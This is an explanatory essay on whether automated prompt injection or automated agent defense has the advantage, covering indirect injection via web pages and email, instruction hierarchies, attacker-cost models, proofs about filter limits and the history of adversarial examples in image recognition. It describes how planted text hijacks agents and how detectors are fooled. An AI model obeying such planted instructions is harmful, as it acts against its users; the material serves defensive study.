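# Automated prompt injection and automated agent defense: which side has the advantage

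## What prompt injection is and how both sides became automated

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker puts instructions where the model will process them, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. The weakness is most serious in agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a terminal. A hijacked chatbot writes something embarrassing, but a hijacked agent can do more damage, such as sending a user's files to a stranger.

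In 2022 people wrote prompt injection attacks by hand, often as jokes. By 2026 models were writing and refining them, and developers were using other models to train agents to resist them. Which side gains more from automation depends partly on how the weakness works and partly on what counts as winning.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the computation again. An agent's sequence usually starts with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request, the conversation so far and the text that each tool returned, such as a web page, an email or a file. Special marker tokens label who supplied each part. Models learn during training to take account of these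 markers, but the markers are only tokens in the same sequence. No separate component stops a sentence in a web page from influencing the output as a sentence from the user would.

Programmers solved a similar problem in older software. Many websites once built database commands in SQL by joining the programmer's text to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could get the database to execute it. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the visitor's text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models allow no such fix, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". David C advised treating the model as an "inherently confusable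 deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using, and planning for some attacks to succeed.

Suppose a home baker asks a browsing agent to summarize a web page about sourdough. The model outputs a call to its browser tool, ordinary software fetches the page, and the page's text is added to the sequence. At the bottom of the page, somebody has left a comment asking any AI that processes it to end the summary by praising a particular brand of flour. The model generates the summary token by token from everything in the sequence, including the comment. Companies train these models heavily to follow requests, so a sentence praising the flour becomes a fairly likely continuation. If the model produces it, the baker gets an accurate summary with an advertisement at the end and has no reason to suspect anything. The person who left the comment never had contact with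 the agent or the baker. If the agent also had an email tool, the same steps could lead it to send a message from the baker's account.

Telling the agent to ignore every instruction on a web page would not quite work. The sourdough page also tells readers to rest the dough overnight, and the summary should include that step. The baker may also ask the agent to follow a page's directions for renewing a library card. Whether a sentence is an attack depends on who wrote it, whom it addresses and what the user wanted, and the model must infer these from the text alone.

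Measurements of models' internal activations suggest that the style of a text strongly affects which role a model assigns it, and can outweigh the role markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built role probes, small classifiers that use these activations to estimate whether a model represents a token as user text, tool output, its own reasoning or another role. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. Then they ran the probes on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model. With the correct markers, the probes gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. With all markers removed, the figure was 83 percent. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user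 markers, it was 85 percent again, and the probability of "user" was only 2 percent.

The same probes also predicted hijackings. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2 percent when the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70 percent when they measured the most. This correlation could have other causes, but it fits the sourdough case, in which a comment phrased like a user's gains some of a user's authority.

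### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection was known privately for a few months before it had that name. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, the company Preamble reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". In September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name a day later by analogy with SQL injection, because developers were also building prompts by joining strings. Willison hoped for an equivalent of SQL's parameterized queries that would keep instructions and data as separate inputs. A note added to the post in April 2023 calls this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current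 models.

Goodside's example is a direct injection, where the person typing the input overrides the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads, so a third party can attack a user who has done nothing unusual. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. They found that text on a web page could steer the chatbot in the browser's sidebar even when the person viewing the page could not see it. An attacker could wait for a search to retrieve the planted text, or email it to a user whose assistant processes the inbox. The harms they listed include theft of personal data, fraud, slanted summaries, and messages that copy themselves from one mailbox to the next.

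Greshake and colleagues noted that prompt injection takes less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning systems, and almost no knowledge of the model. They also noted that an attacker may need to state only a goal, since the hijacked model can work out the details itself. People have since planted prompt injections on real websites.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to break its rules, for example by giving advice its developer trained it to withhold. Willison (2024) objected to calling this prompt injection. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison's test, which counts an attack as prompt injection only if it relies on joining trusted and untrusted text. Some attacks are both, as when a user imitates the developer's instructions to get past a content rule. A jailbreaker controls the user's whole side of the conversation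 and can retry immediately, while someone who plants a comment controls only one passage in a task that somebody else has set. Success rates for jailbreaks are therefore a poor guide to success rates for indirect injection.

### The instruction hierarchy

Since the architecture does not rank the parts of the sequence, developers try to train a ranking into the model. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's scheme. System messages from the application's developer come first, the user's messages second, and text from tools last. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. A lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher ones is called "aligned", and the model should follow it. For example, a car sales bot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks. A "misaligned" instruction opposes the higher ones or is unrelated to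 them. The model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

To teach this, Wallace and colleagues used language models to generate two kinds of examples. For aligned instructions, they split a request into pieces, placed them at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked text were absent. The resulting version of GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 63 percent at withholding its system message and by more than 30 percent at resisting jailbreaks, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. It also sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests. For web pages, the team simplified the problem by treating every instruction found while browsing as misaligned. This is acceptable when the task is to look something up, but less so when the user wants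 the agent to follow instructions on a page or in an email.

The number of ranks has since grown. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an OpenAI model trained to find injections, lists four: system, developer, user and tool. The extra rank separates the rules of the company that runs the model from the application developer's. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and scales the training signal by how far apart the conflicting ranks are.

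OpenAI also ranks sources of instructions in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* recounts that the first version ranked them in the order platform, developer, user and tool, and told the model to treat instructions inside tool output as information. The revision of October 2026 keeps an updated "chain of command", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Both versions describe an aim, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Rijo calls the ranking "a preference, not a partition", which seems right, because training makes a model less likely to obey a web page, and people have to measure how much less likely.

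### What each side can automate

Much of the automation on both sides relies on reinforcement learning. A model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. Over many examples, the model can learn skills that nobody demonstrated to it. This training needs a score that a machine can compute, and one is available unusually often for prompt injection because software can check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a folder, and whether it finished its assigned task.

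Prompt injection attacks can be generated automatically. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to insert instructions into search results, rewarding it whenever the target model followed them. Other automated attackers are ordinary models with a suitable prompt, or search programs that make small changes to a text and keep the ones that work better. When the purpose is to measure or fix weaknesses, this is called automated red-teaming.

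In adversarial training, developers train the agent on attacks they have found, rewarding it for resisting them and for completing its task. When this fails, it is usually because the agent has learned to resist only the attacks in the training set, so careful tests use held-out attacks, meaning attacks, tasks or whole domains that the developers kept out of training. In co-training, or self-play, the attacker and the defender train against each other at the same time, so each adapts as the other improves.

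The remaining piece is the detector, a separate program that screens what the agent is about to read and blocks or flags anything suspicious. A detector can be a list of forbidden phrases, but David C warns that an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. It can also be a language model, but then it is vulnerable to prompt injection itself. In an early example that Willison recorded in 2022, the injected text also asked the detector to report that nothing was wrong, and it did. Modern detectors are harder to fool than that one, which was only a prompt, but they still have to balance missed attacks against false alarms on harmless pages.

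### Measuring an advantage

The usual statistic is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attack achieves its goal. The rate per attempt and the rate per scenario can differ widely. If a tester makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 5 percent. The rate per scenario is 40 percent if those successes are spread across 40 scenarios, but only 5 percent if they all fall in five. In the GPT-Red work, Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as broken when at least one attack in it succeeds, and plot the rate against the number of queries.

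A success rate also depends on the threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker can see, change and query. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute how each change to the text shifts the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, as any subscriber to a commercial agent can. Static attacks come from a fixed list written without regard to the defense under test, so a low success rate against them may mean only that the list is old. Adaptive attacks change in response to how the defense behaves.

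Utility is how well the defended agent still does its legitimate work. An agent that refuses to open any web page has an attack success rate of zero but is useless for browsing, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without a utility figure.

Given all this, "favoring the attacker" could mean at least four different things.

One is success per try, the chance that a single encounter with planted text hijacks the agent. This is the one that matters to the baker, who opens the sourdough page only once.

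Another measure is success over many tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1 percent, that is about 10 percent after ten tries and 63 percent after a hundred. Halving the success rate per try from 10 to 5 percent helps the baker, but an attacker with a hundred independent tries still gets through more than 99 percent of the time. Real tries are seldom independent. The formula can overstate the danger, since repeating a text that has failed in a robust scenario may achieve nothing, but it can also understate it, since an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a large count of successful attacks may be a single attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents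 easier to hijack.

Cost per success accounts for the attacker's money and effort. If a try costs two cents and one in a thousand works, a success costs about $20, plus a share of what the attacker spent developing the method. Whether that deters anyone depends on what a success is worth. Defenders pay for computing power to train their models and to run a detector on every page, and their agents may also do some work less well as a result. The offense-defense balance, a term from the study of war, compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing it at a given level of technology and spending. Automation can move the balance either way because it lowers the cost of both the attacker's tries and the defender's training examples.

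The last is the harm an attack does. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use any tool the model can. By that standard, an agent that only writes summaries may be safer when 20 percent of attacks succeed than an agent with access to a company's payroll when 0.1 percent succeed. A defender who does worse on success per try can still keep the damage small by limiting what the agent can do.

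## Theoretical arguments about which side should win

Much of the theory about attack and defense starts from the fact that attackers act second. A developer releases an agent with a particular defense, and attackers can then study that agent before writing their injections.

### The order of moves

Let L(d, a) be the attacker's gain when the developer uses defense d and the attacker uses attack a. The gain could be the attack success rate or the money the attacker makes. Against any given defense, the attacker will pick the attack with the largest gain, so a developer who commits first should pick the defense for which that largest gain is smallest. The attacker then gets min over d of max over a of L(d, a). If the attacker had to commit first and the developer could respond, the attacker would get max over a of min over d of L(d, a). These are related by an inequality that holds in every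 such game:

min_d max_a L(d, a) ≥ max_a min_d L(d, a)

The attacker does at least as well by moving last as by moving first. For any defense d and any attack a, the best attack on d gains at least L(d, a), which is at least what a would gain against the defense best suited to stopping it. Since this holds for every pair, it holds when d is the developer's best choice moving first and a is the attacker's best choice moving first.

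The inequality does not show how large the gap is. Suppose there are two styles of injection, and a developer can train an agent against only one of them. If the developer chooses first, the attacker uses the other style and always succeeds. If the attacker chooses first, the developer trains against that style and the attack always fails. If a single defense stopped both styles, the order would not matter, because the attacker would learn nothing useful by waiting.

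A developer can also shrink the gap by being unpredictable. In the example, the developer could train two versions of the agent, one against each style, and flip a coin to choose between them for each task. Either style would then succeed half the time. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved a general version of this for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. In their example, an attacker who knows which of two classifiers is in use can make it wrong every time, but a coin flip between the two lowers the error rate to 75 percent. They showed that the gap disappears when both sides can randomize. Randomizing helps less against prompt injection than these results suggest, because an attacker who fails once can often try again.

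In practice both sides keep adapting, so the outcome depends partly on how fast the developer patches. Suppose attackers need nine days on average to find a new attack after each patch, and the developer needs three days to notice the attack and patch it. Attackers then have a working attack for three days in every twelve, or 25 percent of the time. If the developer responds in one day, this falls to 10 percent. Very fast patching therefore approximates the game in which the attacker commits first. However, developers can patch only the attacks they notice, and a comment that hijacks a few agents a week could keep working for months. Automation also shortens the time attackers need to find a new attack.

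### Training against a stand-in

To find the best attack on a defense, a developer would have to test every possible text. Adversarial training uses a stand-in instead, such as a model that searches for strong attacks, an approach that researchers in image recognition had already studied as "robust optimization". The success rate of real attackers can then be split into two parts:

L(d, real) = L(d, stand-in) + [L(d, real) − L(d, stand-in)]

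Training directly lowers only the part the developer can measure. The part in brackets may stay the same or grow, for example if the agent learns to recognize quirks of the stand-in's writing.

The formal guarantees have the same limit. The guarantee in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) covers only future attackers that are "not too different" from those used in training. Roughly, two attackers are similar if the models that are easier for one to fool are also easier for the other. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) extends the theory to attackers stronger than those used in training, with a bound that depends on how much the model's internal features vary under the training attacks.

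*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such protection carries over to other attacks. The researchers trained language models, adapted to work as classifiers, to resist an attack that added a short string of tokens to the end of each text. The protection carried over well to a weaker attack not used in training. When the researchers moved the string to a point 90 percent of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model was reliably protected. Injections can differ in much larger ways than the position of a string, such as in their language, their pretext and the tool they try to misuse. Even if the attacker used to test a defense rarely succeeds, a better one may therefore succeed much more often.

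Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, modeled how quickly the number of possible attacks can exceed what a defender can train against. The attacker hides a request using a combination of techniques, and the defender divides a fixed amount of training effort among the combinations. With 20 techniques used one at a time, ten units of effort stop half of the attacks for a single goal. If the attacker uses three techniques at once, there are 1,140 combinations, and the same effort stops less than 1 percent.

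This calculation assumes that training against one combination gives no protection against any other, which is too pessimistic given what Howe and colleagues found. It also assumes that the attacker knows which combination is weakest. Wu and colleagues showed that a defender who can mislead the attacker about this removes the attacker's advantage from having many combinations to try. They had jailbreaks in mind, where a defender can return a harmless answer that looks like a success. An attacker waiting for a stolen file would be harder to deceive, though a decoy file might work.

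### Repeated tries and when an attack pays

Even a very good defense may fail if the attacker can keep trying. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1 percent, this is 63 percent for 100 tries and over 99.9 percent for 1,000.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, so the attacker does not learn from earlier tries and the defender does not react to them. It also assumes that every try has the same chance of success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and warn that it may not describe adaptive attacks or targets of unequal difficulty.

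Unequal difficulty alone can greatly change how much an attacker gains from repeated tries. Suppose an attacker faces 100 scenarios with an average success rate of 1 percent per try. If every scenario has a rate of 1 percent, the attacker should break about 63 of them within 100 tries each. If ten scenarios have a rate of 10 percent and the other 90 are impossible, the attacker should break those ten but can never break the rest. A test that allowed only one try per scenario would give the same expected score in both cases.

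*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied the cases in between, using data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of these chances fell much more slowly on most models, because a few requests were very hard to jailbreak. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the average share of targets still unbroken after k tries is 1/(k + 1), so the attacker needs about ten times as many tries to cut that share by a factor of ten. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, had no very difficult requests, and its average fell much faster. Researchers still disagree about the exact curve. Earlier work reported a power law, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the curve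 is not a clean power law.

Repeating a request can help an attacker even without clever wording. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older Meta model, with no jailbreak. In their main test, an automated judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was counted no successes. When they sent each request 100 times, the same judge counted a success for half of the requests. Some of these may be errors, since the judge had 100 chances per request to make one. This is less of a problem in prompt injection tests where software can check whether the agent took the forbidden action.

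An attacker who plants text on a public page may care more about the number of victims than about hijacking any particular person's agent. This number is easier to predict. If 1,000 agents read the page and the average success rate is 1 percent, the expected number of hijackings is ten. Whether the outcomes are independent affects only how much the total varies around that number.

This gives a simple condition for an attack to pay. Let N be the number of targets, p the success rate per target, v the value of a success, c the cost of reaching each target and F the fixed cost of developing the attack. On average, the attacker makes a profit if

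N × p × v > F + N × c

or equivalently if p > c/v + F/(N × v). Suppose an attack costs $500 to develop, reaches 100,000 agents through a popular page at no further cost, and earns $5 per success. It pays if more than 0.1 percent of the agents fall for it. An attack on one company that would earn $1 million, with the same $500 cost, pays at anything above 0.05 percent. An attacker who fears prosecution should add the expected penalty to the costs, which raises both thresholds.

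These thresholds are low, but a developer can also change the other terms. Requiring the user's approval for payments reduces v. Fast patching reduces N, because the attack stops working before many agents have read it, and retraining forces the attacker to incur F again. Automation helps the attacker mainly by reducing F and c. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures a model's robustness by how much computation a jailbreak requires, which is closer to what an attacker cares about than a success rate that ignores that computation.

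### What happens as both sides spend more

Automation gives both sides more of what they could already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits from that in general. One of their models concerns software vulnerabilities. A system has N vulnerabilities, the attacker has enough resources to find A of them, and the defender has enough to find and fix D. Each side finds a random selection, so the expected number that only the attacker finds is

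A × (N − D)/N

when neither A nor D is greater than N. Suppose N is ten and both sides spend the same amount. If each finds two vulnerabilities, the attacker is left with 1.6 usable ones on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds eight, the figure is 1.6 again, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More spending helps the attacker at first, because the two sides find different things, and later helps the defender, who runs out of things to fix.

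The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new vulnerabilities appear, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe also give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be safe there, and with enough spending must be able to cover every point. At some lower level of spending, the attacker must be able to exploit a gap. The overall attack must succeed to a meaningful degree if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it fails at every point.

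Prompt injection fits the conditions about coverage badly. Fixing a bug in ordinary software usually removes it, but training an agent against an injection only makes that injection less likely to work. Attackers can also phrase an injection in many ways, and a new version of the model may be vulnerable to new phrasings. Coverage would be more realistic if the many phrasings exploited only a few underlying weaknesses that training could fix. The defender would also benefit if its own automated attackers tended to find the same weaknesses as the adversary's, since Garfinkel and Dafoe found that correlated discoveries favor defense.

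Their model of missile defense may fit prompt injection better. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and the defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors, so more spending on both sides lets more missiles through. Similarly, if a detector catches 99 percent of injected pages, ten times as many injected pages will lead to about ten times as many hijackings, even if the defender pays for ten times as many checks. But the model covers only one round, and a developer who retrains the detector between rounds could do better. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also points out that many companies may not invest in defense at all, in which case the later stage that favors defenders never arrives.

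Howe and colleagues trained language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to detect spam, then gave them varying amounts of adversarial training. For each model, they estimated how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2 percent success rate. At every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. If, for example, the attacker's required computation grew with the square root of the developer's, a hundredfold increase in the developer's computation would increase the attacker's only tenfold.

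In experiments by Howe and colleagues, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, though more computation in total, to reach a given level of robustness. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more computation than defending it. That is a long extrapolation, and their setting differs from prompt injection. The models classified texts and did not use tools, the main attack required full access to the model's weights, and adversarial training was the only defense. Their comparison also concerns growth rates, not totals. A developer trains a model once to protect every user, while their attacker needed new computation for each text, so the attacker's computation could grow more slowly than the developer's and still be larger in total. On the other hand, a real attacker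 may be able to reuse one injection against thousands of agents.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied the capability of the attacker and target models instead of the money spent on them. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using four automated jailbreak methods and 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each request. They removed the attacker models' safety training so that the models would not refuse to attack. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)) so that the difference between two models has no upper or lower limit.

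The attack success rate followed an S-shaped curve in this difference. The median fitted curve gives a success rate of about 31 percent when attacker and target are equally capable, 72 percent when the attacker is one unit ahead, and 7 percent when it is one unit behind. One unit is roughly the difference between exam scores of 73 and 50 percent. Four early Llama models were much more robust than the curve predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the cause was unusually heavy safety training, which in at least one of the models also led to refusals of harmless requests. These exceptions suggest that developers can change how robust a model is at a given level of capability.

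If the same curve held for prompt injection, a company that kept running its agents on an old model would become easier to attack each time someone released a better open model. A developer that kept its agents up to date would be safer, particularly against human attackers, whose abilities do not improve as fast as models do. But the curve comes from jailbreaks of models from early 2025 or earlier, and a general exam is a rough measure of skill at attacking. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model trained specifically to attack could be far more dangerous than its exam score suggests, though they add that such attackers have often worked poorly against newer targets.

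### Filters that know less than the model

Developers often put a small, fast detector in front of a large model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this cannot always work. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for hiding a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a certain amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and makes the result look like an ordinary prompt. The large model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a detector that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

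According to the theorem, no such filter works for certain models. Ball and colleagues built one of these models for the proof and admit that its behavior may be contrived. The result also depends on the standard but unproven assumption that time-lock puzzles are secure. For real agents, it supports only a narrower conclusion, that a filter is at risk whenever the model can interpret something the filter cannot. A developer can reduce this risk by using a filter as capable as the agent, which is expensive, or by examining the agent's internal activations, as the role probes of Ye and colleagues do.

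Ball and colleagues also proved that filtering a model's outputs can be impossible, even for a filter with more computing power than the model. For this result, they assume that it is hard to judge whether an output is harmful, and they note that a filter is trivial to build when judging is easy. Many of an agent's actions are easy to judge. For example, software can check whether a payment is going to an account the user has paid before, without understanding the page that led the agent to propose the payment.

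*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a program that rewrites prompts before the model receives them cannot do all three of these things: leave safe prompts unchanged, rewrite similar prompts in similar ways, and make every output safe. If a safe prompt is gradually changed into an unsafe one, the program must leave it unchanged up to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Because the program treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave the prompt on the boundary unchanged. Under further assumptions, some prompts beyond the boundary also stay unsafe. The theorem does not apply to a detector that blocks one page and passes a very similar one, because such a detector treats similar inputs differently. It also does not cover training, human review or checks on outputs, which make up most of the defenses that developers rely on.

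*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a less rigorous argument that seems more relevant to agents. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the claim is true, but an attacker may send an identical email in which it is false. A fixed rule that trusts such claims lets the attack through, and one that rejects them blocks legitimate requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested existing detectors on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, with one email in each pair claiming some authority for its request. Two detectors from Meta did little better than chance at telling them apart, and one did slightly worse.

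The argument holds only if the agent cannot check the claim. An agent that can look up the approval in the company's own records, or ask the user, doesn't have to rely on the email alone. Checking takes time and may annoy the user, so its practical value depends on how many requests are important enough to check.

### The defender's advantages

The developer of a commercial agent has white-box access to the model and can run attacks on it for months before release, while an outsider has only black-box access. OpenAI has cited its white-box access as an advantage. This access lets the developer train the agent against a simulated attacker that is stronger than most real attackers, although it may not resemble them. Attackers can also practice on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and hope that the same attacks work on the commercial agent.

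Large developers also have more computing power than almost any attacker, and they can spread the cost of training over all their users. The results of Howe and colleagues suggest that each further doubling of a developer's spending less than doubles the attacker's costs, so this advantage is largest when the developer far outspends the attacker. Being able to retrain the model is probably a bigger advantage, because a reliable injection that took weeks to find may stop working overnight, and the attacker has to keep testing it.

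A developer can limit queries from a suspicious account, which reduces the number of tries an attacker gets. If each try independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker with 10,000 tries will almost certainly succeed at least once, while one with 100 tries has about a 10 percent chance. The attacker can respond by opening more accounts. The limit also restricts only the attacker's practice. Once the injected text is on a public page, the tries come from the accounts of ordinary users, whom the developer has no reason to block.

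All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. When a company builds its agent on an open-weight model, attackers can download the same weights, compute gradients and practice attacks without limit. The developer can release a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

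## Earlier arms races in image recognition and Go

Nine years before prompt injection was named, researchers found a similar weakness in image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into categories such as "truck" and "airplane". Changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, could make a classifier choose the wrong category. Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example. They have been attacking and repairing classifiers ever since, and more recently have done the same with programs that play Go.

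Much of the work on images uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color pictures in ten categories. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, and under the most common rules the attacker may change each value by at most 8. An attacker with white-box access can easily find damaging changes by computing a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would make the classifier's answer worse. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers tested against a standard set of four attacks, an ordinary network gets 94.78 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures right when they are unaltered and none right under attack.

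### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the defender's task as one formula:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ in S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct category, and θ is the network's weights. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, δ is one of those changes, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. This is the game from the previous section in which the developer commits first. For each picture, the attacker finds the allowed change that raises the loss the most. E averages this loss over all pictures, and the developer chooses the weights that make the average as low as possible.

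Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. For each batch of training pictures, they first shifted every pixel value by a random amount within a limit of 8 in either direction. They then computed the gradient, moved each value by 2 in the direction that raised the loss, and brought any value that had passed the limit back to it. After seven such steps, they adjusted the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, which kept their correct labels. They then generated new attacks on the next batch using the updated weights. The resulting network correctly classified 87.3 percent of unaltered test pictures and 45.8 percent of those altered by a 20-step version of the attack.

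This works only if the seven-step attack comes close to the worst case. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran a similar attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The runs produced many different altered pictures, but all did about the same damage. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network that resisted this attack would also resist other gradient-based attacks.

Training on weaker or older attacks worked much less well. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on a one-step attack with the full limit of 8, it learned to recognize that attack's narrow range of changes and had no resistance to the multi-step version. Another team prepared strong attacks in advance on one network and added them to the training data of a second. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported that, at about half the usual limit,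 this second network got 16 percent of attacked pictures right, while a network trained by Mądry's method got more than 70 percent. The second network's training also used one-step attacks, which may explain some of the gap, but the result fits the pattern. A fixed set of attacks is based on an earlier network's weaknesses, so training on it can leave a new network's own weaknesses untouched.

### Defenses that failed

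Detectors had the same problem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Two of the detectors, trained on a fixed set of attacks on images of handwritten digits, caught about 98 percent of new attacks of the same kind. But an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector succeeded every time, and it required only about 10 percent more alteration to the images. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed even when the attacker did not know a detector was there.

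A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single leading conference, leaving out those that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed to stop only black-box attacks. Seven of the nine worked by making gradients useless to the attacker, sometimes unintentionally, which hid weak spots from the usual search without removing them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partially. One defense converted pixel values into coarse steps, so that a small change usually had no measurable effect. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80 percent under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30 percent, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone. Another defense randomly resized each picture, and its developers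 had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a way to carry one out, and accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

The two defenses that did not hide gradients, Mądry's and the network with 16 percent accuracy, both performed as their developers had reported.

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with tests against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this testing had helped by attacking thirteen recent defenses. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, and most of the defenses gave no extra protection. The attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the defenses' developers had tried. The developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense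 without working out how their own defense could fail.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample, but the choice was made before anyone knew which would break. Still, this was the third time in four years that defenses had been broken, and the testing was better each time. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak detectors gave little more protection than using each one alone. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported similar failures among defenses for language models.

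### Automating the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. Five years later, Tramèr and Carlini helped build a test of whether language models could carry out such attacks.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of published image defenses and 24 simplified ones from an online course. A model receives a defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them. It breaks the defense if its altered images reduce the classifier's accuracy to less than half the original. Software can check this without human judgment.

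In the first round of tests, the best model on the real defenses, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, getting the defense running in a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, largely because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacked. Attempts cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

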